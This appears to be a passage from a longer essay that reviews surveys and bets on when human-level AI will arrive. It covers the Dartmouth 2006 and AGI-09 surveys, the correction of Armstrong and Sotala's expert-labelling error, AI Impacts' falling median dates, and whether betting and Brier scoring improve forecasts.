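In July 2006, AI researchers met at Dartmouth College to mark fifty years since the workshop that gave the field its name. AI Impacts, a research project that collects forecasts of AI, reports in its *AI@50 Survey* that 41% of the participants surveyed there thought computers would take "more than 50 years" to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". AI Impacts does not know how many people took part in the survey. Many were probably students, and some may have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness, which would make "never" a more natural answer.

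The veterans at the meeting disagreed too. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely but not certain by 2056. Kurzweil was confident that a computer could pass the Turing test within 25 years, but many of those present disagreed.

A survey three years later gave very different results. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, questioned specialists at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, 21 people took part. Their median dates for AI passing a Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. When participants imagined an extra $100 billion of funding, their dates moved by only a few years, although a typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms. According to *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, destinyland's summary on Slashdot, seven of the 21 expected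 AI to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize within twenty years.

People who attend an AGI conference have usually decided that AGI is worth working on, so it isn't surprising that they expected it sooner. The questions were also different, as a computer could pass a Turing test without simulating every aspect of human intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), conducted at Oxford, put the median date for human-level machine intelligence at 2050, but its announcement described it as a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular".

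About four-fifths of the Dartmouth respondents, but few of the AGI specialists, would have sided with someone who bet in 2008 that computers would not match human intelligence by 2058. Koller, who did not expect to see human-level AI in her lifetime, was close to the Dartmouth majority.

### Armstrong and Sotala's predictions

The best-known study of older forecasts is Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions about AI since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these dates to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey.

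The predicted dates varied widely, and predictions fifty years apart were common. The most common choice was 16 to 25 years ahead. A third of the predictions labelled as expert fell in that range, as did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert. Sceptics had long joked that AI is always twenty years away, near enough to matter but too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala called their result weak evidence that experts favour such dates.

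They also tested Kevin Kelly's idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They found no sign of this. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose lifespan they could estimate chose a date within five years of their expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted conclusion, that experts did no better than anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. It did have a column for how each predictor had reached a date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken that entry to mean that the predictor was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and four others appeared among both the experts and the non-experts, depending on whether they had given reasons for a given prediction. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the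 correction.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups disagreed, but we can't tell from this which was more accurate, since most of the predicted dates had not arrived.

The study also found that failed past predictions looked just like current predictions. That would be a poor reason to dismiss the current ones, because a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failures excluded most long-range forecasts.

 

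A reader of *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier LessWrong post about the same data, objected to counting a whole survey as one prediction. How surveys are counted matters most for the early years. In 1972 Donald Michie, who had bet against Levy, surveyed 67 researchers about human-level AI. A list of surveys by AI Impacts gives their median answer as fifty years, or 2022. If each answer counted separately, those researchers would far outnumber the few people who made bold public predictions at the time.

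AI Impacts removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from MIRI's collection of AI predictions, which left 65. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, surveys give dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. This is probably because people with exciting forecasts are keener to announce them. Wagers are public statements too, so people who bet on early AI may be more optimistic than their colleagues, and their opponents may be unusually sceptical.

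### Forecasts since 2016

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers four times since 2016 when they expect high-level machine intelligence, which it defines as AI that can do every task, without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest round, gives the year in which researchers thought the chance would reach 50%: 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait fell from 45 years in the first survey to 18 in the latest.

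AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, so the answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress. It invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues. About 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues.

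The survey's answers depended heavily on the wording of the question. When it asked when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task, the median date was 2098. The difference makes little sense, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. A researcher who held both median views would bet on the machines by 2060 if the wager mentioned tasks, but against them if it mentioned occupations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys.

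The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts. Its definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. In June 2026 it reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* that the median expert saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050. The corresponding date for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047. Because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, their forecasts imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by then.

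The panel's experts also disagree widely, which its median doesn't show. In 2025 the panel estimated the chance that AI will solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put it at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Experts and superforecasters can also differ. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that AI might soon make six years' worth of progress, at its recent pace, in two years.

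In October 2025, Metaculus forecast that a computer would pass a long Turing test in May 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2050 forecast is for AGI, which is much broader than a test of conversation, so the gap between the dates doesn't measure how far the two groups disagree.

In October 2026, the website Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about AGI, which it defined as doing a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already exists and another 44% expected it within five years, though 52% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough. A poll this small is weak evidence about the whole field, but if a fifth of researchers do think AGI is here, a bet that uses the term without defining it could already be in dispute.

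| Year of survey | Who answered | What they expected | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 AI and computing researchers | Human-level AI | About 2022 |
| 2006 | Participants at Dartmouth, number unknown | Computers that simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | AI that passes a Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | Participants in the Oxford survey | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
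| 2016 | Published AI researchers | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2024 | Published AI researchers | The same | 2042 |
| 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI that beats top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |

### Were the experts too optimistic?

The people who made public predictions before 1980 expected human-level AI too soon. All six in AI Impacts' dataset expected it in less than thirty years, so all six predictions had failed by 2010. McCarthy and the others who bet against Levy also expected computers to improve at chess faster than they did.

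Michie's survey suggests that their colleagues were more cautious. Its median answer was 2022, and it's not yet clear how wrong that was. It was at most four years early if the researchers who think AGI already exists are right, but almost three decades early if the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are right about 2050.

The Dartmouth respondents now look too pessimistic, although nobody can score the answer "more than 50 years" before 2056. The later surveys are some evidence, though limited, that experts have been expecting AI too late. The forecast date moved earlier each time, and good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision. But three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time, and a revised forecast is only a new opinion. The 12-year drop between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, is better evidence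 that language models surprised many researchers.

The errors also depend on the kind of task. Barnett and Caplan underestimated how well AI would do on exams and competition mathematics. There is no sign of the same mistake about physical work, since no robot is known to have met Barnett's dishwashing milestone. In the wider economy, Hanson won his bet on workers' share of income, but the bet's limit was so loose that he could have underestimated AI considerably and still won.

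### Does betting improve forecasts?

Supporters of betting argue that people think harder when they have something to lose. The AI Bookie's editors saw some evidence of this. Writing a bet often changed what the two sides disagreed about, and eventually their positions. That is useful, though a clearer position isn't necessarily more accurate. But Barnett read the problems in the MATH test only after he had bet on it.

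To check accuracy, you need many forecasts and a way of scoring them. Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

The score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they believe. If you believe the chance is *q* but state *p*, your expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The second term doesn't depend on *p*, so your expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*. An even bet shows at most whether the bettor thinks the chance is above or below 50%.

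Tournaments also reduce the selection problem, since all the forecasters face the same questions. Caplan's run of 23 wins is impressive, but it can't show how well he would have done on questions someone else chose.

The AI Futures Project ran a survey of AI forecasts for 2025, with no money at stake. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI. The same forecasters had a median date of 2030 for AI that beats people at every cognitive task. Their success on benchmarks gives some reason to trust them, but one good year is a weak test of a forecast for 2030. They also chose to take part and could skip questions.

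People can forecast AI reasonably well without betting on it, at least a year ahead. It is unknown whether they would have done better with money at stake, because nobody appears to have tested the same AI questions with and without bets. The bettors had harder questions, with deadlines three to seven years away, so their losses don't show that betting made their forecasts worse.

Feedback may matter more than the money at stake. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right, which forecasters of human-level AI almost never do. A 27-year bet has the same problem because it gives each side only one result, at the end. If Kapor and Kurzweil had also published their estimated probability of winning every January since 2002, readers could see when each man changed his mind and what changed it.
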